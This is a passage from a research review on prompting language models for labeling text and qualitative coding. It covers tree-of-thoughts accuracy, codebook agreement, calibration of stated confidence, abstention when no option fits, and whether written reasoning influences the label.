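The table shows accuracy, in percent, with a direct answer and then with tree-of-thoughts in the tests by Guo and colleagues.

| Model | News topics | Question types | Film reviews | Irony | Sarcasm |
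|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.4 → 40.5 | 72.5 → 32.1 | 91.1 → 81.9 | 46.7 → 40.4 | 28.6 → 21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 → 71.7 | 82.2 → 68.0 | 90.9 → 83.8 | 72.0 → 62.0 | 77.5 → 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 → 63.0 | 80.2 → 56.8 | 92.1 → 82.7 | 49.1 → 79.2 | 32.1 → 80.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.1 → 49.2 | 86.3 → 54.9 | 92.8 → 82.2 | 67.1 → 75.3 | 55.5 → 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.3 → 64.2 | 86.3 → 73.4 | 94.0 → 83.8 | 71.6 → 74.4 | 58.8 → 69.4 |
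| Kimi-K2 | 84.9 → 79.6 | 87.9 → 79.2 | 94.7 → 87.7 | 71.7 → 73.2 | 61.4 → 66.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 87.9 → 76.8 | 90.2 → 84.9 | 94.8 → 90.6 | 79.0 → 73.7 | 68.3 → 74.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85.6 → 85.0 | 88.1 → 82.0 | 94.4 → 92.8 | 79.3 → 75.9 | 74.9 → 72.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8 → 87.4 | 93.0 → 93.6 | 94.5 → 95.9 | 85.4 → 87.6 | 82.8 → 84.4 |

Tree-of-thoughts lowered accuracy in 25 of 27 comparisons on news topics, question types and film reviews. Both exceptions involved GPT-5.2. It raised accuracy in 11 of 18 comparisons on irony and sarcasm.

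GPT-4o-mini's drop on news topics means that at least 41% of the labels it got right when answering directly became wrong with tree-of-thoughts. Guo and colleagues suggest that the search leads the model to focus on less relevant ideas. In one of their examples, tree-of-thoughts changed the broadband article's label from Sci/Tech to World.

DeepSeek-V3.2 fell to 64.2% on news topics with tree-of-thoughts but rose to 86.5% with one long chain of thought, so long reasoning alone doesn't explain the drop. Bagging of cues, which combines several observations instead of depending on one winning branch, raised accuracy on question types by 0.8 to 3.2 points for four of the five large models. The weak step in tree-of-thoughts may therefore be the model's rating of its own branches. If so, a differential prompt carries a similar risk, because the model must also judge arguments it wrote itself.

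GPT-5.2 lost almost nothing on news topics and gained slightly elsewhere. Newer models may be equally robust, though Qwen3-Max, also a large model, lost 11 points on news topics. Even for GPT-5.2, tree-of-thoughts raised the average score over the five datasets only from 0.873 to 0.880, while using about 17 times as many tokens as direct answers.

Labeled examples conveyed the conventions more efficiently. Adding four to the prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B's direct answers on news topics from 78.5% to 86.0%, higher than any of the seven strategies achieved without examples. But on question types, adding four examples lowered it from 80.2% to 77.2%.

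### Where the sarcasm gain came from

Qwen3-8B's jump from 32% to 80% on sarcasm is the largest gain in the table. But if most of the tweets aren't sarcastic, a model can score well by hardly ever choosing "sarcastic". Macro-F1 guards against this, because rare and common labels count equally in its average. The score for one label, F1, is

F1 = 2c / (2c + false assignments + missed cases)

where c is the number of items the model correctly gave that label. Qwen3-8B's macro-F1 on sarcasm rose from 0.32 to 0.68, so the improvement is real.

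The same figures also show how the answers changed. With only two labels, every error is a false assignment for one label and a missed case for the other. Each label's F1 is therefore 2c/(2c + E), where c is the number of correct answers for that label and E is the total number of errors. Accuracy gives E and the total number of correct answers, and macro-F1 then shows how the correct answers divide between the labels. The table gives approximate results for the 1,400 tweets, assuming that nearly every answer was a valid label.

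| Model | Strategy | Correct in the larger class | Correct in the smaller class | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct answer | 200–250 | 200–250 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | Tree-of-thoughts | 1,000 | 125 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct answer | 990 | 95 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tree-of-thoughts | 575 | 185 | 0.51 |

Guo and colleagues do not report how many tweets are sarcastic, but judging by these counts, the larger class has roughly 1,000 to 1,200 tweets and is almost certainly the non-sarcastic one. A program that always answered "not sarcastic" would be right 71 to 86% of the time, so Qwen3-8B's 80% accuracy is unremarkable. But the program's macro-F1 would be below 0.47, well short of Qwen3-8B's 0.68.

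Qwen3-8B labeled at least 750 non-sarcastic tweets as sarcastic when it answered directly. Tree-of-thoughts prompting removed most of these errors, but the model also found fewer of the sarcastic tweets. Plain chain-of-thought and self-consistency corrected part of this bias too, raising accuracy to 58.6% and 69.5% respectively.

Llama-3.1-8B changed in the opposite direction. It rarely chose "sarcastic" when it answered directly. With tree-of-thoughts prompting, it found about twice as many sarcastic tweets but also labeled hundreds of ordinary ones as sarcastic. Reasoning seems to have shifted how readily each model chose "sarcastic", and whether accuracy rose depended on how readily the model chose it when answering directly. A differential prompt could cause similar shifts.

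### Interviews and codebooks

The short texts in TextReasoningBench came with bare label names, whereas a codebook gives the model rules to reason from. Researchers usually measure how well two coders apply such rules with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each coder kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If nearly every item has the same label, chance agreement is high, and kappa can be low even when the coders almost always agree.

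In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning helps GPT-4.1 apply a codebook. They scored each of 60 interviews with middle-school mathematics teachers on four themes, from 0 (no evidence) to 2 (explicit evidence). One theme, "quantity", covers whether the teacher treats a number as an amount with a unit. Two experts set the reference scores, discussing their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

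The first draft of the prompt contained the codebook and examples. The researchers compared the model's scores with the experts' on five practice interviews, then clarified the boundaries between neighboring scores and changed the examples. They ran both the draft and the revised prompt with and without four reasoning steps, which told the model to find the relevant text, compare it with the definition, judge how strong or complete the evidence was, and convert that judgment into a score.

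With the first draft of the prompt, the reasoning steps lowered kappa from 0.43 to 0.36. With the refined prompt, they raised it from 0.49 to 0.60, and the number of interviews with all four scores correct rose from 20 to 28. This is probably because a model reasoning from vague rules produces a confident justification for its own interpretation of them. If so, a team should clarify its codebook before adding a differential prompt.

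The gain varied by theme. Kappa rose from 0.24 to 0.39 for "quantity" but did not improve for "covariance", which concerns two quantities that change together. The reasoning steps resemble part of a differential prompt because they require the model to judge how complete the evidence is. But the model considers each theme separately and never has to argue for an alternative score.

These differences rest on few decisions. With the refined prompt, percent agreement rose from 76 to 80%, or about ten of 240 scores, and Tang and colleagues did not test whether the changes could be due to chance. "Covariance" shows how sensitive kappa can be to a few decisions. Without the reasoning steps, the model agreed with the experts on 93% of interviews, but kappa was 0.20 because chance agreement was about 91%. A majority vote over ten runs raised agreement by about two interviews, to 97%, and kappa to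 0.49.

#### Reasoning models and competing needs

Reasoning made a bigger difference in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026), which tested 46 configurations of recent models on 150 invented interviews with refugees about what they lack. Many speakers mention several needs, and the model has to choose the main one from nine codes, including "food", "education", "other" and "unrelated response". The choice is similar to the one in the clinic-visit example, where the speaker gives two reasons for a missed appointment.

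The codebook contains rules for conflicts between codes. For example, if a clinic refuses to treat someone because of their ethnicity, the correct code is "inclusivity", not "medical treatment", because discrimination calls for a different response from a shortage of medicine. A model can't infer this rule from the names of the codes.

The researchers measured agreement with the human reference by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. They report results with built-in reasoning off and on for five models, and alpha was higher with it on for all five, by roughly 0.13 to 0.24. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0.61 to 0.82, and Gemma 4 26B from 0.66 to 0.90.

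The result shows that reasoning can help a great deal when the text is complicated and the codebook has rules for resolving conflicts. But nobody told these models to list rival codes, so the result doesn't show whether a differential prompt would add anything.

The remaining errors are the kind a differential prompt is meant to fix. The human coders had also rated how relevant every other code was to each interview. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, missed the main need, it nearly always chose another important need that the speaker had mentioned. It did this in 6.6% of its answers and was plainly wrong in fewer than 1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a secondary need in 14.9%. A list of candidates would probably have included the correct code in most of these cases, so the models' main difficulty was deciding which of two real needs was the main one.

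Real interviews are likely to be harder to code. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote these transcripts from outlines that specified the main need, so each had an intended answer. The two human coders disagreed on only 5.3% of them. The team works largely for KoboToolbox, which has an interest in the outcome because it has built AI coding into its data-collection platform.

### Rare codes and plausible rivals

A codebook often contains codes that apply to only a few passages but matter most to the researchers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding*, studied conversations in which medical students question a simulated patient. Each question or remark receives one of 12 codes. More than half are routine background questions, and less than 3% are questions that reflect reasoning about the mechanism of a disease, such as "Does the pain get worse when climbing stairs?"

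GPT-4o's kappa was 0.75 for routine questions and 0.15 for questions about disease mechanisms. The models often gave the mechanism questions a broader code, such as the one for routine questions or for questions about a symptom's features. Small classifiers that the researchers trained on labeled examples did much better on common codes, but their kappa was also zero or close to it on several rare codes.

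The researchers then asked about one code at a time, with the models answering yes or no to each of the 12 codes for each of 500 turns. Kappa was below 0.20 for most of the rare codes. About 60% of the answers were "no", so the models accepted nearly five codes per turn on average. A turn usually has only one correct code, so about nine in ten answers should have been "no". Li and colleagues interpret the 60% figure as a possible bias toward "no", but the models said "yes" too often.

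That figure points to a risk in differential prompting. A model that considers a code in isolation can justify almost any code loosely related to the text, which is another reason to ask for the evidence against each candidate as well as for it.

Li and colleagues also tested a workflow that has the main parts of a differential, but in which a person makes the choice. A trained classifier coded 500 turns and flagged 44 where it was unsure or had chosen a rare code. GPT-4o then suggested candidate codes with a rationale for each, and an expert reviewed these suggestions and made the final decision. Kappa rose from 0.62 to 0.66, and the expert needed about 45 minutes. When the language model made the decision instead, kappa stayed at 0.62.

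Li and colleagues did not test an expert working without the candidate codes and rationales, so the expert may have done better because of them or because of greater knowledge. Still, GPT-4o did not improve the labels by itself, which suggests that it was better at proposing codes than at choosing among them.

### Discussion between model coders

Human coders often settle difficult passages by discussing them. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) used the same procedure with two instances of GPT-4o-mini, on texts from education, law, sociology and medicine, with five codes from each field. Each instance marked a code as present, absent or undecidable and gave its reasons. When the two disagreed, they discussed the case for up to three rounds. If they agreed, they wrote a new coding rule. Both instances later coded the whole dataset again with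 the discussions and new rules in the prompt.

The instances agreed with each other far more than they agreed with the reference labels. Their kappa was above 0.85 for every code in every dataset, while their F1 averaged 0.68 and fell to 0.31 for the worst code. Two copies of one model share most of its mistakes, so their agreement is poor evidence that a label is correct. Their disagreements were more informative. Accuracy averaged 0.60 when the instances conflicted or at least one chose "undecidable".

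Codes with longer discussions or more unresolved disputes tended to have higher accuracy in the second round of coding. Kim and Mitchell suggest that arguments over borderline cases clarify which cases a code covers. The associations are weak, though, and come from only 20 codes, which may differ in other ways that affect both the discussions and the accuracy.

If the explanation is right, the written arguments in a differential prompt could help a team write missing codebook rules even when they don't change a passage's label. That use is untested. None of these codebook experiments had one model list rival codes, give the evidence for and against each, and then choose, so they don't measure the effect of a full differential prompt.

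### When the reference label may be wrong

All the scores so far treat the human label as correct, but human coders can be inconsistent. Burnham gives an example from a well-known set of tweets about Donald Trump. Two of the tweets support Univision, a television network that was then in a dispute with Trump. The coders labeled one as against Trump and the other as neutral, probably because only some of them knew about the dispute. A model that gives both tweets the same label will be marked wrong on at least one.

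Close cases are common when a text leaves out the context. In Burnham's data, the human coders disagreed on 19.5% of the texts that mentioned Trump by name and on 34.0% of those that didn't. A third person settled these disagreements, and the final labels don't show how close the decision was.

Agreement among human coders doesn't guarantee that they are right. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (July 2026), Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues had three trained people and five models code 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. The codebook had 72 codes, and a message could receive several. To compare two sets of codes, the researchers divided the number of codes they shared by the number of distinct codes across the two. The human coders scored 0.52 against one another and 0.30 on average against the models. Judged by agreement with human coders, the usual standard, the models had done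 much worse.

The researchers then showed an education expert 855 pairs of code sets without revealing their source. The expert had a preference in 515 comparisons between a human and a model, choosing the human codes 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference easily explained by chance. The choice of model mattered more. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 58.8% of comparisons and Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 37.3%.

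The human coders seem to have shared a habit of leaving out some codes. In disputed cases, the expert accepted the code for English language arts skills 61% of the time when a model had applied it and 30% of the time when a person had. The pattern reversed for "tiered scaffolding" (giving students different levels of support), where the expert accepted 86% of the human applications and 27% of the models'. These percentages come from few cases, with a median of 18 disputed pairs per code.

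The study relied on one expert, and another might have sided with the human coders more often. The study shows that agreement and quality can differ, but it can't establish which labels are correct.

Mistakes in the reference labels can make a differential prompt look worse than it is, because the prompt encourages a model to consider codes that a cautious coder might skip. Suppose the reference label is wrong for ten of 100 passages, and the old prompt reproduces all ten mistakes. If the new prompt corrects five of them, the score counts those corrections as new errors. A team can check for this by giving a sample of the changed labels to someone who doesn't know which prompt produced them, as Liu and colleagues did with their expert.

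## Confidence, and knowing when no label fits

An expert can't check every label, so a research team needs to know which ones to doubt. The team can ask the model how confident it is in each label and send the least certain passages to a person. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence roughly matches how often it is right.

People usually aren't well calibrated. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) gives typical figures from earlier experiments in which people judged their own answers.

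| Stated confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | about 75% | 15 points |
| 100% | about 80% | 20 points |

Suppose a wrong code is five times as bad for the team as having to do a check. A check is then worthwhile whenever a code has more than a one-in-five chance of being wrong, so the team should check every code with a confidence below 80%. If the model were as overconfident as the people in the table, the team would not check codes with 90% confidence, even though a quarter of them were wrong.

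Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each row:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in row b and N is the total. If 40 answers fall in the first row, 40 in the second and 20 in the third, the error is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.14. A prompt could reduce the error to zero by getting the model to state 60%, 75% and 80% instead of 70%, 90% and 100%. The answers would not change, and the same 70 would be correct.

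Calibration error can be low even when the confidence scores don't help identify mistakes. If the model stated 70% for all 100 answers and got 70 right, the error would be zero, but the team couldn't use the scores to find the 30 mistakes. Many researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

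A model's confidence can mean its token probabilities or the percentage it writes down, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that one can be well calibrated while the other is not. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, also separate confidence in one answer from uncertainty over all the possible answers. If a model gives "transport" 50%, the other half may belong entirely to "work conflict" or be spread over four codes. A list of candidates with probabilities shows how that half is divided, which the 50% alone does not.

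### Reasons for and against, in people

Koriat and colleagues suspected that people become overconfident because they look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen. In their first experiment, 68 volunteers answered ten two-option questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. They also stated the probability, from 0.5 to 1, that each answer was right.

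For another ten questions, participants filled in a two-by-two table with every reason they could find for and against each option. They rated the strength of each reason before choosing an answer and stating a probability. These people were following the full differential procedure with two candidates.

Calibration improved markedly. The volunteers got more answers right and were less confident, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they rated at 0.9 or above. Practice might have helped, since they had all done the ordinary questions first, although calibration didn't improve over successive sets of ordinary questions in the second experiment.

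That second experiment separated the effects of supporting and contradicting reasons. Two hundred volunteers chose an answer, wrote down their reasons and then stated their confidence. One group wrote a reason that supported its choice, another wrote a reason that contradicted it, and a third wrote one of each. Only the contradicting reason clearly improved calibration. The supporting reason had no effect, probably because people think of such reasons unprompted.

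Writing one reason of each kind brought only a small improvement, which could be due to chance. The contradicting reason in this group was often an afterthought that qualified the supporting one. The researchers then had 44 more people write one reason for each option before choosing, and calibration still didn't improve. The order of writing and choosing therefore doesn't seem to explain the success of the first experiment, although people may have chosen silently before they wrote anything. The first experiment more likely succeeded because people had to write *all* the reasons.

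This suggests that one token objection per candidate may not be enough in a differential prompt. Objections are also hard to produce. Eleven of the 66 people who had to contradict their own choice wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. If a model keeps writing "nothing" as the evidence against the code it ranks first, it has probably skipped the most useful step.

People also made little use of the opposing evidence they had written down. In the first experiment, confidence correlated with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (0.66) but not with that of the first reason for the rejected one (0.00). The exercise seems to have made people more cautious in general, but not most cautious where the opposing case was strongest.

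### Arguments for every answer, in models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Trusting*, applied a similar idea to GPT-3.5. They told the model that each option in turn was the answer and asked it to explain why. They then showed the model all the explanations and asked for its best guesses, with a probability for each. They repeated this step with the explanations in different orders and averaged the results. An argument for a rival option also counts as a contradicting reason in Koriat and colleagues' sense, even though the model never had to argue against an option.

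The researchers fixed the model's answers beforehand and compared only the confidence scores, so accuracy could not change. On CommonsenseQA, ECE fell from 0.026 without the explanations to 0.009 with them, and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.84. On film reviews, ECE fell from 0.242 to 0.045. When the researchers discarded the half of the reviews with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the rest rose from 95% to 100%.

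Extra text alone doesn't explain these gains. When Li and colleagues replaced the arguments for each option with the same number of ordinary chain-of-thought explanations, AUROC fell on all six datasets. On film reviews it dropped from 0.88 to 0.72.

The method has weaknesses that matter for a differential prompt. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, AUROC rose but ECE got worse, from 0.089 to 0.157. With another model, GLM-4, the arguments made almost no difference on CommonsenseQA. The order of the arguments also mattered a great deal, and a differential answer written in a single reply has only one order. Without shuffling, AUROC on film reviews was 0.76, lower than the 0.83 the model reached with no arguments.

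### Options that already contain the answer

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine models on three sets of factual questions. In one condition, the model answered freely and stated its confidence. In the other, it chose from the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini. With the options, accuracy rose in all 27 comparisons and expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 25. The table shows some of the results, first with free answers and then with options.

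| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard) | GPT-4o | 35.1% → 73.4% | 0.450 → 0.037 |
| SimpleQA (hard) | Llama-3-8B | 4.8% → 44.0% | 0.810 → 0.361 |
| FaVIQ (medium) | GPT-4o | 56.2% → 81.4% | 0.315 → 0.036 |
| TriviaQA (easy) | GPT-4o | 89.7% → 95.6% | 0.071 → 0.083 |
| TriviaQA (easy) | GPT-4-turbo | 90.4% → 95.4% | 0.025 → 0.048 |
| TriviaQA (easy) | Llama-3-8B | 67.4% → 78.9% | 0.221 → 0.113 |

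These gains don't show what happens when a model writes its own alternatives. Chhikara's options always included the right answer, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. On the hard questions, GPT-4o got 1,569 right with options that it had gotten wrong without them, and 137 wrong that it had gotten right. Many of the 1,569 were probably answers that it could recognize but not recall. A list that the model writes itself can't help in this way if it leaves out the right answer.

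Most of the improvement in calibration may come from the model's higher accuracy when it sees the options. Without them, GPT-4o was right on 35% of the hard questions and had a calibration gap of 45 points, so its average confidence was probably about 80%. If its confidence had stayed at 80% when it saw the options, the gap would still have shrunk to about 7 points.

On the easy questions, calibration got slightly worse for GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated their confidence, but this can't fully explain GPT-4o's result. GPT-4o got only about 4.5% of these questions wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 4.5 points of its 8.3-point calibration error. The rest must come from answers that were right more often than its stated confidence implied.

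A direct answer with a codebook already has the benefit that Chhikara measured, so a differential prompt has to improve on that.

### Candidates with their own probabilities

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, came closer to a differential prompt. They told the model to list all the possible answers and give each a probability, with a total of 1. For open questions, the list also had to include "None of the above". The answer with the highest probability became the final one. They did not ask the model for evidence against each candidate.

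They compared this with asking the model for one answer and a confidence level, and with asking for two guesses and a probability for each. The exam questions were multiple choice, and the open questions were trivia and diagnoses from case reports.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy, one answer → full list | ECE, one answer | ECE, two guesses | ECE, full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Exam | 72.0% → 71.4% | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
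| GPT-4.1 | Open | 67.2% → 66.9% | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Exam | 66.3% → 65.6% | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 58.3% → 57.3% | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-4B | Exam | 53.5% → 54.5% | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B | Open | 30.3% → 32.4% | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |

Accuracy hardly changed, while ECE fell by 40 to 67%. GPT-4.1's AUROC on the exam questions rose from 0.65 to 0.76, so it did more than lower all its confidence scores. Answering the exam questions resembles coding with a codebook, since the model can see every option. These results are the best evidence that listing alternatives can make a model's confidence more useful even when it doesn't improve the labels.

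Removing the prompt's requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 raised GPT-4.1's error on exam questions from 0.136 to 0.223. Removing "None of the above" raised Qwen3-4B's error on open questions from 0.331 to 0.501, because the model had to divide all its confidence among the answers it could think of. The calibrated version of Multi-Answer RL also divided all its confidence among the answers it listed for trivia questions.

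Listing alternatives made results worse on olympiad mathematics. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 67.0%, and its expected calibration error rose from 0.239 to 0.305. Wang and colleagues point out that a model works toward one result in such problems and has few plausible alternatives to list.

#### Rating each candidate separately

Probabilities that add up to 1 may still be poor estimates of how likely each candidate is. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, therefore have the model rate each candidate in a separate call. A model that has no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The two ratings can't both be right, which shows that the model is guessing.

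The method divides the confidence in the answer, f(c₀), by the total for the answer and its rivals whenever that total exceeds 1:

adjusted confidence = f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(cᵢ))

Confidence in the actor's first birth year drops to 0.6/1.2, or 50%. The full formula also gives less weight to rival answers that repeat one another or don't contradict the chosen answer. In the clinic example, if a model separately rated "transport" at 80% and "work conflict" at 70%, confidence in "transport" would drop to 80/150, or 53%, and the passage would go to a person.

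On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.338 when it listed and rated its guesses in one reply, and 0.213 when it rated them separately. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.535 and 0.208. AUROC didn't improve much for Gemini and fell slightly for GPT-4.1, from 0.63 to 0.61. Separate ratings therefore brought the models' stated confidence closer to their actual accuracy on average, but hardly helped to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

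Wang and Stengel-Eskin also found that a list in one reply was sometimes worse than a single rating. Gemini's ECE was 0.535 with the list and 0.409 when the researchers derived its confidence in one answer from token probabilities. This seems to contradict Wang, Ma and Liu, but Wang and Stengel-Eskin's lists were longer, and the model didn't have to make the probabilities add up to 1 or reserve a share for "None of the above".

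### Asking "could you be wrong?" afterward

A user can also ask for alternatives after the model has answered. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, took the title question from research on human decisions and tried it on ChatGPT-4o. In one example, the model answered a multiple-choice question about "Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder", an invented disease of an invented organ. It chose a patient profile, although the options included "I don't know or cannot answer". When Hills asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that the disorder appeared to be hypothetical or fictional.

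Hills ran each example more than ten times with similar results but did not measure accuracy. All his examples start from an answer with something wrong or missing, and ChatGPT begins each reply by agreeing that it could be wrong. If it would also agree after a correct answer, the "yes" contains no information, and only the reasons that follow can help. These examples can't show how often the question would lead a model to abandon a correct label.

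*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding every valid solution to scheduling and arithmetic problems. Models without long reasoning found few of the solutions but were highly confident that their lists were complete. When the researchers added "Wait, there may be other solutions" after the first answer, one such model found more correct solutions and a larger share of its answers were right, but its overconfidence fell only slightly.

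Asking models to look for faults improved their confidence estimates more. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had AI agents estimate whether completed software work was correct. With the ordinary prompt, one agent gave a plausible one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. Telling agents to search for bugs first lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude but stayed at about 0.55 for GPT. The search raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

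Asking a model how confident it is after it has answered has a drawback, because models state higher confidence in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models the same answers to exam questions, either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher in the first case, with gaps ranging from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3-30B.

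The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so the model had not chosen most of the answers attributed to it. An answer's position in the conversation was enough to raise the model's confidence in it. A team can avoid the problem by pasting the passage and the proposed code into a new conversation and asking how likely the code is to be right.

Listing alternatives before the answer can change the label, for better or worse, while a check afterward can leave the label alone and change only the confidence. That makes the later check safer when the existing prompt already works well. It is riskier if the model may also revise its label, because it can then replace correct labels with wrong ones. None of these studies of models tested the same arguments in both orders, so they can't show which order gives better confidence estimates.

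### When the right option is missing

Giving a model a list of options seems to make it less likely to decline to answer. In Chhikara's experiment, Gemma2-9B failed to give a definite answer to 33% of the hard questions when it answered freely, but to only 2% when it was given four options. That was harmless because one option was always right, but a codebook may have no code that fits.

Handler and colleagues, who removed the correct option from half of their medical exam questions, also tested a second version of the prompt. In it, they told the model that it must abstain unless it was highly confident in one option, and that withholding judgment was always safer than guessing. The table shows how often the models still chose an option when none was correct on AfriMed-QA, an exam set from African medical schools.

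| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that encourages abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% | 66% |
| Average | 70% | 48% |

The average fell by about the same amount on the other exam. Grok 3 improved most, but it got fewer of the answerable questions right. The other four models lost only 1 point of accuracy on average.

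Even that small loss can matter when most passages have a correct code. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passages fit no code and the model behaves as these four did on average. The stronger prompt would prevent about 10 wrong codes among those 50, but it would also lose about 10 correct codes among the other 950, where accuracy falls by 1 point. The stronger prompt is still worthwhile if the model abstains on most of those 10 passages, because a person can then code them, whereas a wrong code may go unnoticed.

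Both versions requested a choice, a confidence score and a short rationale, in that order. If the models followed that order, they chose an option before writing any argument. A differential prompt would put the arguments first and might make it easier to see that every option has a serious objection. Handler and colleagues did not test this.

#### A differential that should have been a question

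Handler and colleagues also tested the models on health questions that lacked important context but contained no sign of danger. Under the ordinary prompt, the models answered 73 to 96% of these questions without asking for clarification, which counted as premature closure.

The patient with hand tremors is one of these cases. Grok 3's detailed list of possible causes scored 0.08 out of 1 on criteria written by physicians. When a prompt encouraged it to express uncertainty, Grok 3 mentioned possible causes only briefly, told the patient to see a health professional and explained when the tremor would be an emergency. That response scored 0.75. The first response listed more causes but didn't acknowledge that nobody could choose between them from what the patient had written.

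A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a safe response either. In another case, the models were told to write notes for sending home a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed sending the child home under both prompts, sometimes naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis in the same notes.

A list of alternatives is therefore not an admission of ignorance. The model can name five causes and still assume that the answer is among them and that it has enough information to choose. The clinic template partly guards against this with "none fits" and "unresolved". A team that also wants a confidence score could add two steps before the final code, though no experiment has tested this wording:

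```
5a. Confidence. Divide 100 points among the candidates, all other
   codes together and "none fits". Each share is the chance that
   a careful coder using this codebook would choose that answer.
5b. Missing information. If no single answer has at least 80 points,
   state what you would need to know, and write "check" in step 6.
```

The threshold of 80 comes from the earlier assumption that a wrong code is five times as bad as a check. It works as intended only if codes given about 80 points are right about 80% of the time. The team has to measure this on passages that people have already coded.

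## When the written arguments mislead the model or the reader

The written arguments in a differential answer can fail in three ways. They may have no influence on the label and only justify a choice the model had already made. A weak argument may lead the model to choose a wrong label when it would otherwise have chosen the right one. Or the text may persuade a reader to accept a wrong label. These failures need separate tests, because arguments that never affected the model can still persuade a reader.

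### Whether the arguments influence the label

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer by cutting, editing or replacing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Cox and colleagues, for example, replaced all of the reasoning with an ellipsis and counted how often the model then gave a different answer.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested single steps in mathematical solutions. They slightly altered the numbers in one step, had the model answer immediately, and measured the change in the probability of its original answer. With the earlier steps intact, the change shows whether the model needs the step. With the earlier steps altered as well, it shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer by itself. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

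score = ½ (|change, earlier steps intact| + |change, earlier steps altered|)

The researchers call a step "decorative" if it contributes almost nothing to the answer. On a set of competition problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less, meaning they moved the probability by at most half a percentage point on average. In some of these steps the model appeared to check its own work, but most were intermediate calculations, which have no close counterpart in an argument about a diagnosis or a code.

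Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, used multiple-choice questions, which are closer to choosing a label. They gave six reasoning models finished reasoning with a changed conclusion. Some versions only stated that another option was correct, and others added a coherent justification. The table shows how often four of the models gave the new conclusion as their final answer.

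| Model | Hard science, stated | Hard science, justified | General facts, stated | General facts, justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 23% | 20% | 86% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 17% | 43% | 74% | 90% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 15% | 28% | 42% | 59% |
| QwQ 32B | 17% | 21% | 10% | 12% |

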